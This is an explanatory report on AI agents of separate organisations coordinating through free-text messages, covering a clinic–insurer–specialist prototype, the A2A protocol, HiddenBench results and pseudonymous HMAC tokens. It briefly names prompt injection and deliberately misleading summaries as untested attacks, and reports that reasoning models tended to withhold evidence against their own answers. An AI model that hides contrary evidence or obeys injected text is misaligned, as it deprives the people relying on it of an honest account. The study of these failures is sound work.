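# Coordination in plain language between AI agents of different organisations: what it can and cannot guarantee

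## What plain-language coordination between organisations' agents is

In plain-language coordination, AI agents that belong to different organisations work on one task by sending each other short written messages. Each organisation keeps its own records and software. In the strict form, plain-language-only coordination, the agents exchange only free text, and the organisations have no agreed list of fields, no common reference numbers and no record that both can read. The arrangement became practical only with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which let the agents on both sides read and write ordinary prose.

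An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, data and permissions, acting on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. The model reads a request and writes text, which may include a call to a tool such as a file search or a booking system. If the agent's permissions allow it, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. For example, a company may be the principal of an agent that books its business trips, with access to staff calendars and a travel budget.

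Posting a parcel abroad illustrates the other basic terms. The customs form is a schema, an agreed list of fields, with their types and permitted values, that a message must follow. A clerk can therefore reject a form if the weight is missing. The tracking number is an identifier, a code that picks out one thing and that everyone involved uses for it. The tracking page is shared state, which sender and recipient can both read to see how far the job has got. A courier's note asking a neighbour to take the parcel round after six is a handoff, a message by which one agent passes work or findings to the next. Coordination in plain language alone uses handoffs like this note, but no schemas, identifiers or shared state.

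### A clinic, an insurer and a specialist

*Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (Vaughan and Vaughan, 2025) describes a small working example in which three agents, representing a clinic, an insurer and a network of medical specialists, together work out whether a patient's insurance covers a treatment for knee pain. Each party runs its own installation, or node, of Orpius, a platform for running agents, with its own storage and secret keys. The patients, insurance plans and medical guidance are all invented.

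| Party | What it holds | What reaches it | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Five patients: names, birth dates, severity and duration of pain, limits on movement, earlier treatment | A user's request to confirm cover for one patient | To the insurer: a coded patient reference, the symptoms, the limitations, earlier treatment and the proposed treatment |
| Insurer | An enrolment table of five members in three plans, and six coverage rules | The clinic's inquiry, then the specialist's opinion | To the specialist: a clinical account without the patient reference. To the clinic: one combined verdict |
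| Specialist network | Two short extracts of guidance on knee complaints | The insurer's clinical account | A recommendation, a reason of one to three sentences and, optionally, next steps |

The agents call one another in sequence, and the answers return by the same route. A user asks the clinic's agent to confirm cover. That agent loads the patient's record and uses the treatment named in the request. If the request names none, it picks the most plausible one from the data. It then computes a pseudonymous token, which lets the insurer find the right member without receiving the clinic's patient number, and writes a paragraph to the insurer. The insurer's agent looks up the token in its enrolment table and the treatment in its coverage rules. Where cover depends on whether the treatment is clinically appropriate, it writes to the specialist's agent, which consults its guidance and answers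 "appropriate now", "appropriate after steps" or "not currently appropriate". The insurer's agent combines that opinion with the coverage rule, and the clinic's agent returns the result to the user. The clinic's agent does all its work in a single step and asks no clarifying questions.

"Plain-language-only" describes only the content of these messages, which the agents write as free text about the case. The channel that carries them is ordinary software, configured as strictly as any other web service. Each organisation exposes one "operation", a setting that fixes which agent receives outside requests and which tools it may use for the caller. Another node can reach that operation only if someone has given it the address and an access key.

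Vaughan and Vaughan also express the design in symbols. If *D* is the clinic's data and *q* is the request it receives, the clinic sends the message *m* = *f*(*D*, *q*), where *f* covers everything its model and tools do to turn a record into a paragraph. The insurer's conclusion is *r* = *R*(*D′*, *m*), where *D′* is the insurer's own data and *R* is its own reasoning. The second formula does not include *D*, so the insurer's conclusion about this patient's knee depends on the clinic's data only through *m*. Both *f* and *R* include language models.

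The three organisations did, however, agree on some rules for their messages. The instructions to the clinic's agent list what an inquiry must contain, and the instructions to the specialist's agent list the three permitted recommendations. These lists constrain the messages much as a schema would, but they are written only in prompts. A model usually follows its prompt, but no program can reject a message that breaks the rules.

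Vaughan and Vaughan acknowledge that they have almost no results. They ran the system by hand a few times to check that it worked. They did not measure accuracy, speed, cost, robustness or failure handling, or test whether its behaviour stays stable when the model, its randomness setting or the wording of the prompts changes. No clinician reviewed the output. They did no security testing, and they list attacks they left out, including prompt injection (text planted in a message or file to hijack the model that reads it) and deliberately misleading summaries. A few successful runs are enough for their stated goal, which was to demonstrate feasibility.

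### Why some organisations want this and others want forms

The usual alternative to plain-language coordination is an integration project, in which engineers from both sides agree on fields, map each company's database to them, and write and maintain the connecting code. According to *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), an announcement from the project behind the A2A Protocol, a messaging standard for agents, handing work between agents built on different frameworks used to require custom code "for every new pairing". Ten organisations that all deal with one another form 45 pairs. Two agents that can both read plain language need far less preparation.

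A second attraction is that the organisations don't have to pool data. Regulation and contracts often forbid a clinic to copy its records into an insurer's system, and Vaughan and Vaughan start their design from this constraint. The clinic's files stay at the clinic because the nodes are separate. Plain language contributes little to this, since two organisations that exchanged completed forms could keep their databases just as separate.

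The third advantage is that the insurer can replace its claims system without telling the clinic, provided its agent can still answer messages. A well-designed form also hides the database behind it, so this advantage too is smaller than it first looks. The main benefit of free text is that it can carry facts nobody foresaw. A clinic's agent can mention that a patient's kidney disease rules out the usual painkillers, even if the form has no field for it.

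Researchers were designing agreed formats for agents' messages before language models existed. In the early 1990s they developed KQML, in which software agents exchanged messages labelled with operations such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, gave every message a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) compare language-model agents with that earlier tradition. They acknowledge that natural language brings "unprecedented flexibility" but note that it is prone to ambiguity, which formal languages were meant to prevent.

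In the prototype's data, one of the insurer's plans covers a knee injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy. If the inquiry were a form with a whole-number field for weeks of physiotherapy, a ten-line program could reject any inquiry that left it blank. In free text, the clinic may write "home exercises" or "some physio in the spring", and a model has to decide whether that counts, usually without anyone noticing that it made a decision.

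Most designers have combined free text with structured data. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols in active use and finds that every agent-to-agent protocol among them combines the two and keeps a record of the session. Two of the nine let the parties negotiate a schema while they are running. The clinic prototype is unusual in lacking supports that working protocols keep, which makes it useful for finding out what those supports are for. The paper also reports an argument by the developers of Agora, one of the nine, that no protocol can be fully versatile, efficient to run and easy to adopt all at once. Free text is versatile and easy to adopt, but it is less efficient to run because a model has to read every message.

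### What a messaging standard settles

The best-known standard is Agent2Agent, or A2A. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that the current stable release was 1.0.1 and that a release candidate for 1.1 was out.

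A2A specifies how one agent finds another. An organisation publishes an agent card, a small machine-readable file at a standard web address, which lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the ways a caller can authenticate. The standard also defines three technical formats for sending a request. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, explains that all three must be functionally equivalent, so a client can use the first format on the card that it supports.

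A2A's most important feature for joint work is that it defines the status of a task. Each task has its own number and is always in one of a set of defined states: submitted, in progress, waiting for more information or authorisation, or ended as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A message sent to a task that has ended produces a named error. This gives both sides a limited but valuable form of shared state, which the clinic prototype lacks. Under A2A, the insurer's agent could pause the task to ask how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient had, and both sides' software would show that the case was waiting on the clinic.

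A message in A2A consists of parts, each of which can hold text, a file, a link or structured data. Two organisations can use text alone, so A2A can carry plain-language coordination, but the people who deploy it choose between free text and agreed fields. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also contains a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents collaborate on declared capabilities and exchanged information without revealing their plans or tools. A client therefore learns that a task is "completed" from the other agent's report, which can give that status even when the answer is wrong.

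The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) also notes that A2A does not define what skills mean. A skill is a name, some tags and some example requests, and a model or a hand-written routing table still has to judge which tasks match it. A2A has no standard directory of agents either. An organisation can sign its card cryptographically, which proves that nobody has altered the card since, but a person still has to decide whether the holder of the signing key is a company worth dealing with.

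Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into the same limits in practice, as they describe in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026). At Eon, a phrase like "active customer" can legitimately mean different things to different teams and regions, so the right answer depends on who is asking. The A2A protocol had no proper place for the asker's identity, so the engineers put it in a field meant for grouping conversations. They note that this works because Eon controls both ends. They also had to write their own extension to carry provenance, the information a second person needs to check an answer. They would still choose A2A again, mainly because a customer's administrator can now connect an outside agent by pasting in an address and credentials, with no new code from Eon.

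It is hard to establish how much of this happens between companies. A2A Protocol reports backing from more than 150 organisations and production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but its announcement names no two companies whose agents work together. Dougherty (2026), a developer who likes the standard and recommends it, wrote in September in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that A2A "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced multi-agent work still takes place on a single machine. Eon's case is only partly between companies, since two of the three kinds of remote agent it describes are its own and the third is whatever a customer chooses to connect.

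Counts of agent cards show interest in A2A, but a card is only a published address. Lane (2026), in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*, reports 934 cards that conform to the standard. An undated tally on the directory site APIs.io, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers with a card, of which 258 have one that conforms. The card Lane found for the social network X comes from a documentation platform and does not show that X's agents do business with those of other companies. Support for A2A is broad in 2026, but there is little public evidence of agents from separate companies sharing a task through it. The clinic prototype, which uses the stricter arrangement of free text alone, is still a demonstration with invented patients.

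### Enforced, measured and assumed

Someone who has to approve such a system will hear many claims about it that deserve different degrees of trust, even though they are all made with the same confidence. They will hear, for example, that the insurer cannot see patient files, that the agent consults the specialist when it should, and that the summary contains what the insurer needs.

The first is an enforced property, which holds whatever the models write because software outside them ensures it. The insurer's agent cannot open the clinic's patient file because the insurer's node has no route to the clinic's storage, and no message can create one. The guarantee depends on the quality of the platform and how its administrators have configured it, and Vaughan and Vaughan leave a formal security analysis to future work. However, a security hole would be a software fault, which an engineer can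 find and fix for all future messages.

A measured rate is how often something held in tests with particular models and tasks. The insurer's agent is supposed to write to the specialist whenever cover depends on clinical appropriateness, but no one has measured how often the prototype does this. To find out, someone would have to prepare a few hundred cases with known answers, run them and count. A handful of good runs proves very little, because an agent that failed at this step 45 per cent of the time would still get through five runs in a row about once in twenty attempts. By the same reckoning, three hundred independent runs without a failure would make a failure rate above 1 per cent unlikely. Even that result would apply only to one model, one set of instructions and cases like those in the test, and the rate would have to be measured again after the insurer changed its model.

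An assumption is something the arrangement needs but nobody has enforced or measured. Some assumptions are written as if they were enforced. Vaughan and Vaughan write that the specialist "never receives identifiers or tokens", but the only safeguard they describe against the insurer's agent passing on the token is an instruction not to. The most important assumption is that the clinic's opening paragraph contains everything in the patient's record that bears on the decision, because the insurer decides from that paragraph alone. If the clinic's agent leaves out six weeks of physiotherapy, the insurer's agent cannot tell this patient from one who never had any.

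## Deciding whether a short summary can carry the task

The clinic's arrangement depends on its paragraph including everything the insurer needs. A better model at the insurer cannot make up for a missing fact, but before building anything, an organisation can find out whether a planned message would leave one out.

A message is sufficient if the receiver could work out the joint decision from it and the receiver's own data. It can still be short, because it needs to keep only what the decision depends on in the sender's data. The patient's address and most of the medical history, for example, make no difference to cover. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) formally defines information as "decision-sufficient" if at least one decision is the best available in every case consistent with it. A planned message is therefore insufficient if it would describe two cases identically when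 they have no correct decision in common. "Persistent pain despite earlier treatment" is insufficient because it fits both patients who have completed the physiotherapy their plan requires and patients who have not.

### Facts and estimates

Agents often send a judgement instead of the facts behind it, because a judgement is shorter and discloses less. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, use a simple example to show how much information this can lose. One agent knows which connector a customer ordered, and another knows which connector arrived. There are two types, equally likely on each side and independent of each other, and each agent estimates the chance of a match. The first agent sees that the customer ordered type A, but the delivery could be either type, so it reports 50 per cent. It would have reported the same for type B, and the second agent also reports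 50 per cent whichever type arrived. Both reports are accurate, but together they reveal nothing about whether the connectors match, which the agents could have determined by sharing the two types.

Chu and Shen call what disappears here the reporting loss. Let *Y* be the answer, *S* the information that everyone shares, *U* the agents' private evidence, and *P* the probabilities the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from its own evidence. The loss is

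Δ = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*)

*H* is entropy, the uncertainty about *Y* that remains given the information to the right of the bar. *I* is conditional mutual information, which is how much the private evidence could further reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the shared information and the reports. In the connector example, one bit of uncertainty remains after the reports and none after the facts, so the loss is one bit, or 0.693 in the natural units (nats) that Chu and Shen use. Since the formula assumes perfect reports, better models can't reduce the loss. Replacing *P* with any other planned message gives the loss for that message.

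A probability estimate is sometimes a sufficient summary. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each read one sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all three see the result of a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection is right 75 per cent of the time and every reading points to a fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and adding one sensor reading raises them to 7 to 1, so each agent reports 87.5 per cent. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97 per cent, which is what someone with all four readings would conclude. This rule recovered the right probability for all 32 combinations of readings with both of the main models Chu and Shen tested, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

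The rule works because the sensors provide independent evidence about one fact. The compatibility task has a different structure. One agent has an order's required connector, capacity and temperature rating, the other has the product's specifications, and neither list reveals much about compatibility on its own. Over 60 test cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and forwarding the specifications gave 60. Both Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly right, so the 16 errors came from sharing only probabilities. In a further task with nine settings, the larger model's extra error stayed within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss, which suggests that designers can estimate this kind of loss by calculation. The smaller model's extra error differed more from the calculated loss because the model also made its own mistakes.

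Whether a patient qualifies for a treatment is a question of the connector type, because answering it requires both the clinic's file and the plan's conditions. A summary such as "the patient seems a good candidate" is therefore a poor substitute for a specific detail such as "six weeks of physiotherapy, ended in March".

### When the sender does not know the question

A clinic that sends facts still has to choose which ones. Chu and Shen study this with a lookup task. One agent holds a manual that marks each of *K* error codes "service" or "no service", and another agent knows which code has appeared. If the agent with the manual must write first, its message has to cover every code, which takes *K* bits because the table can take 2^*K* forms. Tolerating occasional errors lowers that number, but it still grows in proportion to *K*. If the other agent names the code first, the question takes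 about log₂ *K* bits and the answer takes one. For 1,024 codes, that is 11 bits in total instead of roughly a thousand.

The experiment used 100 manuals, half with 16 codes and half with 64, and limited messages to 64 text tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, not the pseudonymous tokens that stand for patients). Without a question, software sent as many entries as would fit, usually seven, and these included the needed entry in only 29 cases. The reader had to guess in the rest and got 74 of the 100 answers right overall. When the agents could ask first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. When the manual's holder could see the code from the start, a single message also produced 100 correct answers, so asking no longer had an advantage.

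The advantage of a question and a reply over a single message also disappeared when the message was compact enough. Software that wrote the table as hexadecimal digits, which pack four entries into one character, could fit a 64-entry manual and the question into about 30 tokens. One such message did as well as a question and a reply in all 50 cases tried. Compact messages are harder to read, though. With 1,024 entries, the whole table fitted within a 256-token limit, but the 27-billion-parameter model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, so the message had delivered the information the model needed. The question-and-reply version got all 25 right without the larger limit, but used about eight times as much computation as the single message had under the original limit, because it took three model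 calls instead of one.

Asking first works only if the question is sent. Gemma, a small Google model, left the question out in 32 of 50 exchanges and scored 35, slightly below its 37 without asking. The smaller Qwen model also occasionally sent an empty message. In 17 of its 18 errors of this sort, the reader then answered with complete certainty, so a receiver cannot rely on expressed doubt to reveal that something is missing. Software could refuse to continue without a question, but the channel would then have to distinguish questions from other text, which coordination in plain language alone does not do.

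In the clinic prototype, the patient's record corresponds to the manual, and the insurer's coverage rule determines which entry matters. The clinic's agent writes first, without seeing the rule or asking any questions. The insurer could improve this by replying with a question, or by publishing its conditions so that the clinic's agent knows what the insurer needs before it writes. Sending the whole record would also work, but the record is meant to stay at the clinic.

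### Recommendations, probabilities and calibration

The shortest message of all is a recommendation, such as "approve". Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare recommendations with probabilities in a constructed problem where each new fact changes the meaning of the ones before it. Three fair coin tosses, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each come out as +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that "yes" is the right action is

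*p* = 0.5 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

When *b*₁ = +1, *b*₂ = −1 and *b*₃ = +1, *p* is 0.45 and the best action is "no". Alice speaks first, then Bob, then Alice again.

| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | "Yes" |
| Bob | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | "Yes" (his own estimate is 0.55) |
| Alice | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so "no" | "Yes" (her estimate is still 0.70) |

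Bob would also have recommended "yes" if his toss had been +1, because his estimate would then have been 0.85. Alice therefore learns nothing about *b*₂ from his "yes", and without *b*₂ she cannot use *b*₃. Further rounds would only repeat the first recommendation. The pair ends on the worse action whenever *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time. The loss in this example is small, since the action they choose is right 45 per cent of the time in those cases, against 55 per cent for the alternative. It could be larger with other weights.

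Exact probabilities recover everything because Bob's message can take only four values, 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15, and each corresponds to one combination of the first two tosses, so the other agent can work out the tosses from the number. In the connector example, every combination produced the same number, 50 per cent, so the number could not show which combination had occurred. A probability is useful to a partner to the extent that different evidence leads to different numbers. An agent that writes "probably yes" for both 0.55 and 0.85 loses that distinction and is again sending only a recommendation.

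Real models do not report exact probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives 70 per cent are correct. Models can be too confident, and they can lean towards whatever the previous speaker said. Shi and colleagues correct for both errors by fitting a function to past conversations with known outcomes. The function takes an agent's raw forecast and the message before it, and returns a corrected forecast. They prove that in the coin problem this restores the exact probability, provided that the previous message was exact and that the distortion can be reversed because it never maps two different probabilities to the same report.

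The next experiment tested four OpenAI models of different strengths, including GPT-5, on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each saw half the squares and took turns sending a message about the next move. Messages stating probabilities did no better than messages recommending a move for three models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. With corrected probabilities, every model solved at least twice the share of mazes that it solved with raw probabilities over four rounds.

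Part of that gain came from the layout of the mazes, which ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the fitted correction. After several rounds, GPT-5 gained slightly more from the fitted correction than from the crude rule, which is modest evidence that it used the finer information in the numbers.

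The most directly relevant result for plain-language coordination comes from a test in which agents passed on their full written responses. Success fell to nearly zero for both models tested this way, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it saw the whole map. The responses were long and included the agent's reasoning, so the test does not show that a well-chosen paragraph of facts would fail. It does show that free text can be less useful than a number even when it carries far more information.

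To use calibrated probabilities, two companies would need past cases with known forecasts and outcomes. They would have to refit the correction whenever either side changed its model, because calibration is measured from past cases and may not hold after the change. For most decisions like the clinic's, sending the facts is simpler.

### Whether models share what only one of them holds

The experiments with fixed formats do not show whether language models select the right facts to pass on in ordinary conversation. Psychologists have used "hidden profile" tasks to study the same question in people. In these tasks, the facts that every group member has favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by combining facts that they hold individually. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026)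 introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy, with a mudslide on its walking trails. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Each of these facts looks minor alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which still has a driveway.

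Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. More discussion did not reliably help. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues studied more closely, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups peaked at 23 per cent after 15 rounds and fell to 13 per cent after 20. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. People also struggle with these tasks, but less. On the same three, human groups chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts.

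Li and colleagues traced most of the failure to facts that agents never mentioned. When they instructed GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, accuracy reached 46.7 per cent on the three tasks. When they attached each agent's full information to its first message, accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent. Software that attaches the facts guarantees disclosure, whereas an instruction to disclose works at some measured rate. GPT-4.1 also reached 80 per cent without full disclosure when agents spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts each, plus a reason why the leading option might be wrong, before voting.

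More recent results confirm that what agents say to each other matters more than how much they say. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) ran HiddenBench in November with four copies of Qwen3.8-27B and varied what the copies exchanged.

| What the four agents exchanged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Messages on a common board | 36.9% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% |
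| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84.1% |
| Only their own private facts | 95.9% |
| Nothing: one agent had all the facts and the same computing budget | 94.2% |

He et al. attribute the low scores to agents writing down conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, which their readers then adopted in place of the missing facts. The same model went from making about one in three decisions correctly to nearly all of them once its messages contained only facts, so the 30.1 per cent average is not a fixed limit on what groups of models can do.

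Another remedy is to have a controller direct the conversation. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides after each message what the group needs next, such as a challenge to the leading answer or a new fact from the agent that has spoken least. Average accuracy on HiddenBench over 12 models was 83 per cent with the best version of the controller, against 26 per cent when agents took turns. Asking quiet agents for facts contributed most. This would be awkward between companies, because one party would have to run the controller and every agent would have to report its current beliefs to it. The method also tries out several possible next messages when it checks its choice and keeps only one, but between organisations the discarded messages would already have disclosed their contents.

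Agents may also hold back disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a group in which an agent that disagrees with the majority still states the majority's answer with probability *c*. An agent that does this comes to adopt that answer at rate *a*, while open disagreement corrects other agents at a net rate γ. A correct minority can win the group over only if *c* is below γ / (γ + *a*). If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the benefit of discussion. The threshold applies only when each agent sees the answers of at least three others, so it does not describe an exchange between two companies. The paper also found that models that reason before answering tended to disclose evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence,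 which could well matter in such an exchange.

### What a short message should contain

In HiddenBench, each agent receives a few plainly worded facts, but the clinic's agent has to find the relevant ones in a patient's file. Park and colleagues measured the difference with real contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical records and source code. They identified the smallest set of facts that settled each decision. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when a team had to combine those facts than when one model received them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the team's members had to find the facts in source documents. A test that gives agents the key facts will therefore overstate how well a planned arrangement would work.

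On two collections of legal tasks, raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens (about a sentence) to 128 (about a paragraph) increased GPT-5.5's score from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain, so a paragraph was enough for these tasks.

Park and colleagues also found a drawback to asking questions. In their finance tasks, a coordinating agent put a specific question to one participant at a time. A participant that held nearly all the key facts tended to answer only what it was asked. Letting participants take turns did better than questioning by 17.8 points when the facts were evenly spread, and by 31.4 points when one participant held nearly all of them. Most of that extra loss disappeared when the question came with a list of the topics on which the participant had evidence and an instruction to cover each. An insurer's agent that asks about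 weeks of physiotherapy should therefore also ask what else in the record bears on the treatment.

Extra participants can also do harm. On a set of tax problems, the success rate fell from 69.7 to 22.5 per cent when participants who held none of the key facts received documents to draw on. Deleting their messages before the final decision brought it back to 68.9 per cent. An organisation should join the exchange only if it holds something the decision needs.

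A message can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, give the example of a supplier that passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections is accurate but may reverse a purchasing decision. The researchers tested rules for cutting a discussion down to a short note for a final decision-maker, using two small open models and two DeepSeek models. Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned was no better on average than keeping facts at random. Keeping the facts relevant to the decision did better on average, but it failed when the misleading facts were relevant too. Whichever rule produced the note, accuracy tracked the balance of evidence in it for and against the right option.

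The models also gave extra weight to a fact when its label listed many agents as holding it. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in the classic arrangement, where the misleading facts are the widely shared ones. The same error could arise between organisations if a clinic, a hospital and a laboratory all report one test result and the insurer's agent counts it as three confirmations. A message should therefore give the source of each fact, and include the strongest facts against the sender's own request.

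### Sorting a task

The following steps take a few hours with someone from each organisation who knows the work.

1. Write down the decision, the rule that determines it and every fact the rule uses, and note which organisation holds each fact.
2. Draft the message the sender's agent would write, and look for two cases that it would describe identically but that need different decisions. If there are any, add the missing fact. Replace estimates and recommendations with the facts behind them, unless they are independent clues of the sensor kind and someone has checked their calibration.
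3. Ask whether the sender can tell which facts the receiver will need. If it cannot, see whether the receiver could publish its criteria or ask a short question.
4. Place the task in one of the rows below. In a chain of agents, repeat the exercise for every hop, since each one can lose something.

| Class | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | The sender knows which facts matter, and they fit in a paragraph | Cover for a knee injection, if the insurer has published the plan's conditions |
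| Suitable with questions | Which facts matter depends on something only the receiver knows, but each answer is short | The same request, if the insurer does not publish its conditions |
| Unsuitable | The decision depends on many records on both sides at once, or on a fact the sender may not disclose | Finding every disagreement between two companies' ledgers of 10,000 invoices |

A task that looks suitable in a written assessment still needs a trial. The trial should use invented cases, so that nobody has to pool real records. One agent gets all the facts, and the others work from messages. If the fully informed agent fails, the model cannot apply the rule, and better messages will not fix that. If only the others fail, the next step is to check whether the messages contained the deciding fact. If the fact is missing, the sender's instructions need work; if it is there, the receiver misread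 it.

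## Referring to the same person, thing and rule without shared identifiers

A message can contain every fact needed for a decision and still fail, because the receiver may connect those facts to the wrong patient, treatment or rule. Reference numbers prevent this within an organisation, but two organisations that exchange only prose have to describe what they mean, and a description may fit several things or none.

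### Finding a person from a description

Suppose an insurer has 500,000 members, and a clinic's agent writes to it about a woman born in 1968 who lives in a certain district. If the members divide evenly between two sexes, 60 birth years and 200 districts, there are 24,000 possible descriptions, and about 21 members fit each one. The insurer's agent cannot tell which of the 21 the clinic means. If the clinic gives the full date of birth instead, an average of 0.06 other members fit, and about 94 times in 100 nobody else does.

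Picking out one of 500,000 members takes about 18.9 bits of information. Sex, birth year and district supply only 14.6 bits, but adding the day and month of birth brings the total to 23.1. A description that reliably picks out the right member is therefore effectively an identifier.

Real populations are less evenly distributed than this. A 97-year-old may be the only one in her district, while twins at one address share a birth date and often a sex. Records also go out of date. If the patient has moved and the insurer still has the old address, the patient's own record no longer fits the description. Usually no other member's record fits either, and the insurer's agent can report that it found no match. In about one case in 18, however, another member's record fits, and the agent finds an apparently perfect match to the wrong person.

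Sometimes the clinic can avoid referring to the patient. In the clinic prototype, the coverage rules depend on the insurance plan, so a clinic that knew the patient's plan could ask what that plan requires for a knee injection. The clinic would learn the terms, but not whether this patient is a current member.

### How the prototype's token works

Even if the prototype's insurer received a description, it could not match it to a member, because its enrolment table contains only each member's token, insurance number, plan and status. Vaughan and Vaughan use the token to link the two organisations' records.

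1. The clinic's software takes its own patient number, such as CLN-0001, removes any surrounding spaces and converts the letters to capitals, so that differences in typing do not matter.
2. It feeds the result and a secret key into HMAC-SHA256, a standard keyed hash function.
3. It writes the output as 64 hexadecimal characters.
4. The clinic's agent includes these characters in its message, and the insurer's agent looks for the same characters in its enrolment table.

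A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed number of bits, 256 in this case, in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. HMAC applies the hash *H* twice to mix in the key *K*:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *a*) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *m*))

Here *m* is the cleaned patient number, *a* and *b* are fixed bit patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The same number and key always give the same token, and nobody without the key can compute it. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated token, so the cleaning step is important. Vaughan and Vaughan print their formula twice, once without the step that removes spaces, and two programs that followed the two versions would produce different tokens for a number followed by a stray space.

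A wrong token is safer than a wrong description because it has a negligible chance of matching another member, so the insurer finds nobody. But in the prototype, a language model writes the paragraph containing the token, so it has to copy 64 characters correctly. Models can also invent references. In a household simulation described in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), one agent's message named objects by codes that neither agent had observed. It is safer for software to insert the token and check it on arrival.

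The insurer cannot have computed the tokens in its table, because the secret key never leaves the clinic's node and the insurer does not hold the clinic's patient numbers. Someone must have computed the tokens with the clinic's key and placed each one beside the right insurance number before the agents exchanged their first message. To do that with real patients, the two organisations would have to match their records on details they both hold, such as the insurance number or a name and birth date.

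The token in Vaughan and Vaughan's system is a shared identifier, because both organisations use it for the same person, although the paper describes the system as working without any. Vaughan and Vaughan acknowledge that any such design requires the clinic to supply a reference that the insurer can resolve. The prototype therefore relies on one identifier arranged in advance as well as free text, so it does not show coordination in plain language alone.

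The arrangement also needs upkeep. The insurer must add a row to its table for each new patient, and changing the key invalidates every token. A second clinic with its own key would need its own set of tokens. Vaughan and Vaughan mention that the insurer could instead issue a temporary code, which the patient would collect and give to the clinic. This would remove the need for a table of tokens but add a step to every case.

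### A refusal that the insurer's rules do not support

Vaughan and Vaughan print one exchange, about patient CLN-0001, along with the three organisations' data, so readers can check the exchange line by line.

| What the agents wrote | What the data tables contain |
|---|---|
| Clinic: moderate knee pain that limits stairs and prolonged standing | The same, with a duration of 12 weeks |
| Clinic: two weeks of anti-inflammatory painkillers, and home exercises | The same |
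| Clinic: proposed treatment is "conservative management" | Insurer's rules for two treatments only: a knee injection and a course of physiotherapy |
| Specialist: appropriate now; continue physiotherapy if not already completed | No physiotherapy in the patient's record |
| Insurer: appropriate, but not covered under the current plan | Physiotherapy covered by all three plans, with no conditions |

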